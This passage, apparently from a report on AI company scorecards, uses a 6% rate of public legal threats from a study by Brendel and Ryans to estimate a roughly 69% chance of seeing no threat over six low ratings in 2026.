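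The 6% figure is still a useful guide to how rare open legal threats might be. The 2026 scorecards contain six low ratings. If AI companies threatened or sued over 6% of their low ratings, there would be about a 69% chance of seeing no threat or lawsuit over those six. Brendel and Ryans counted only responses that became public within two weeks, so the rate could be higher if private letters were included.
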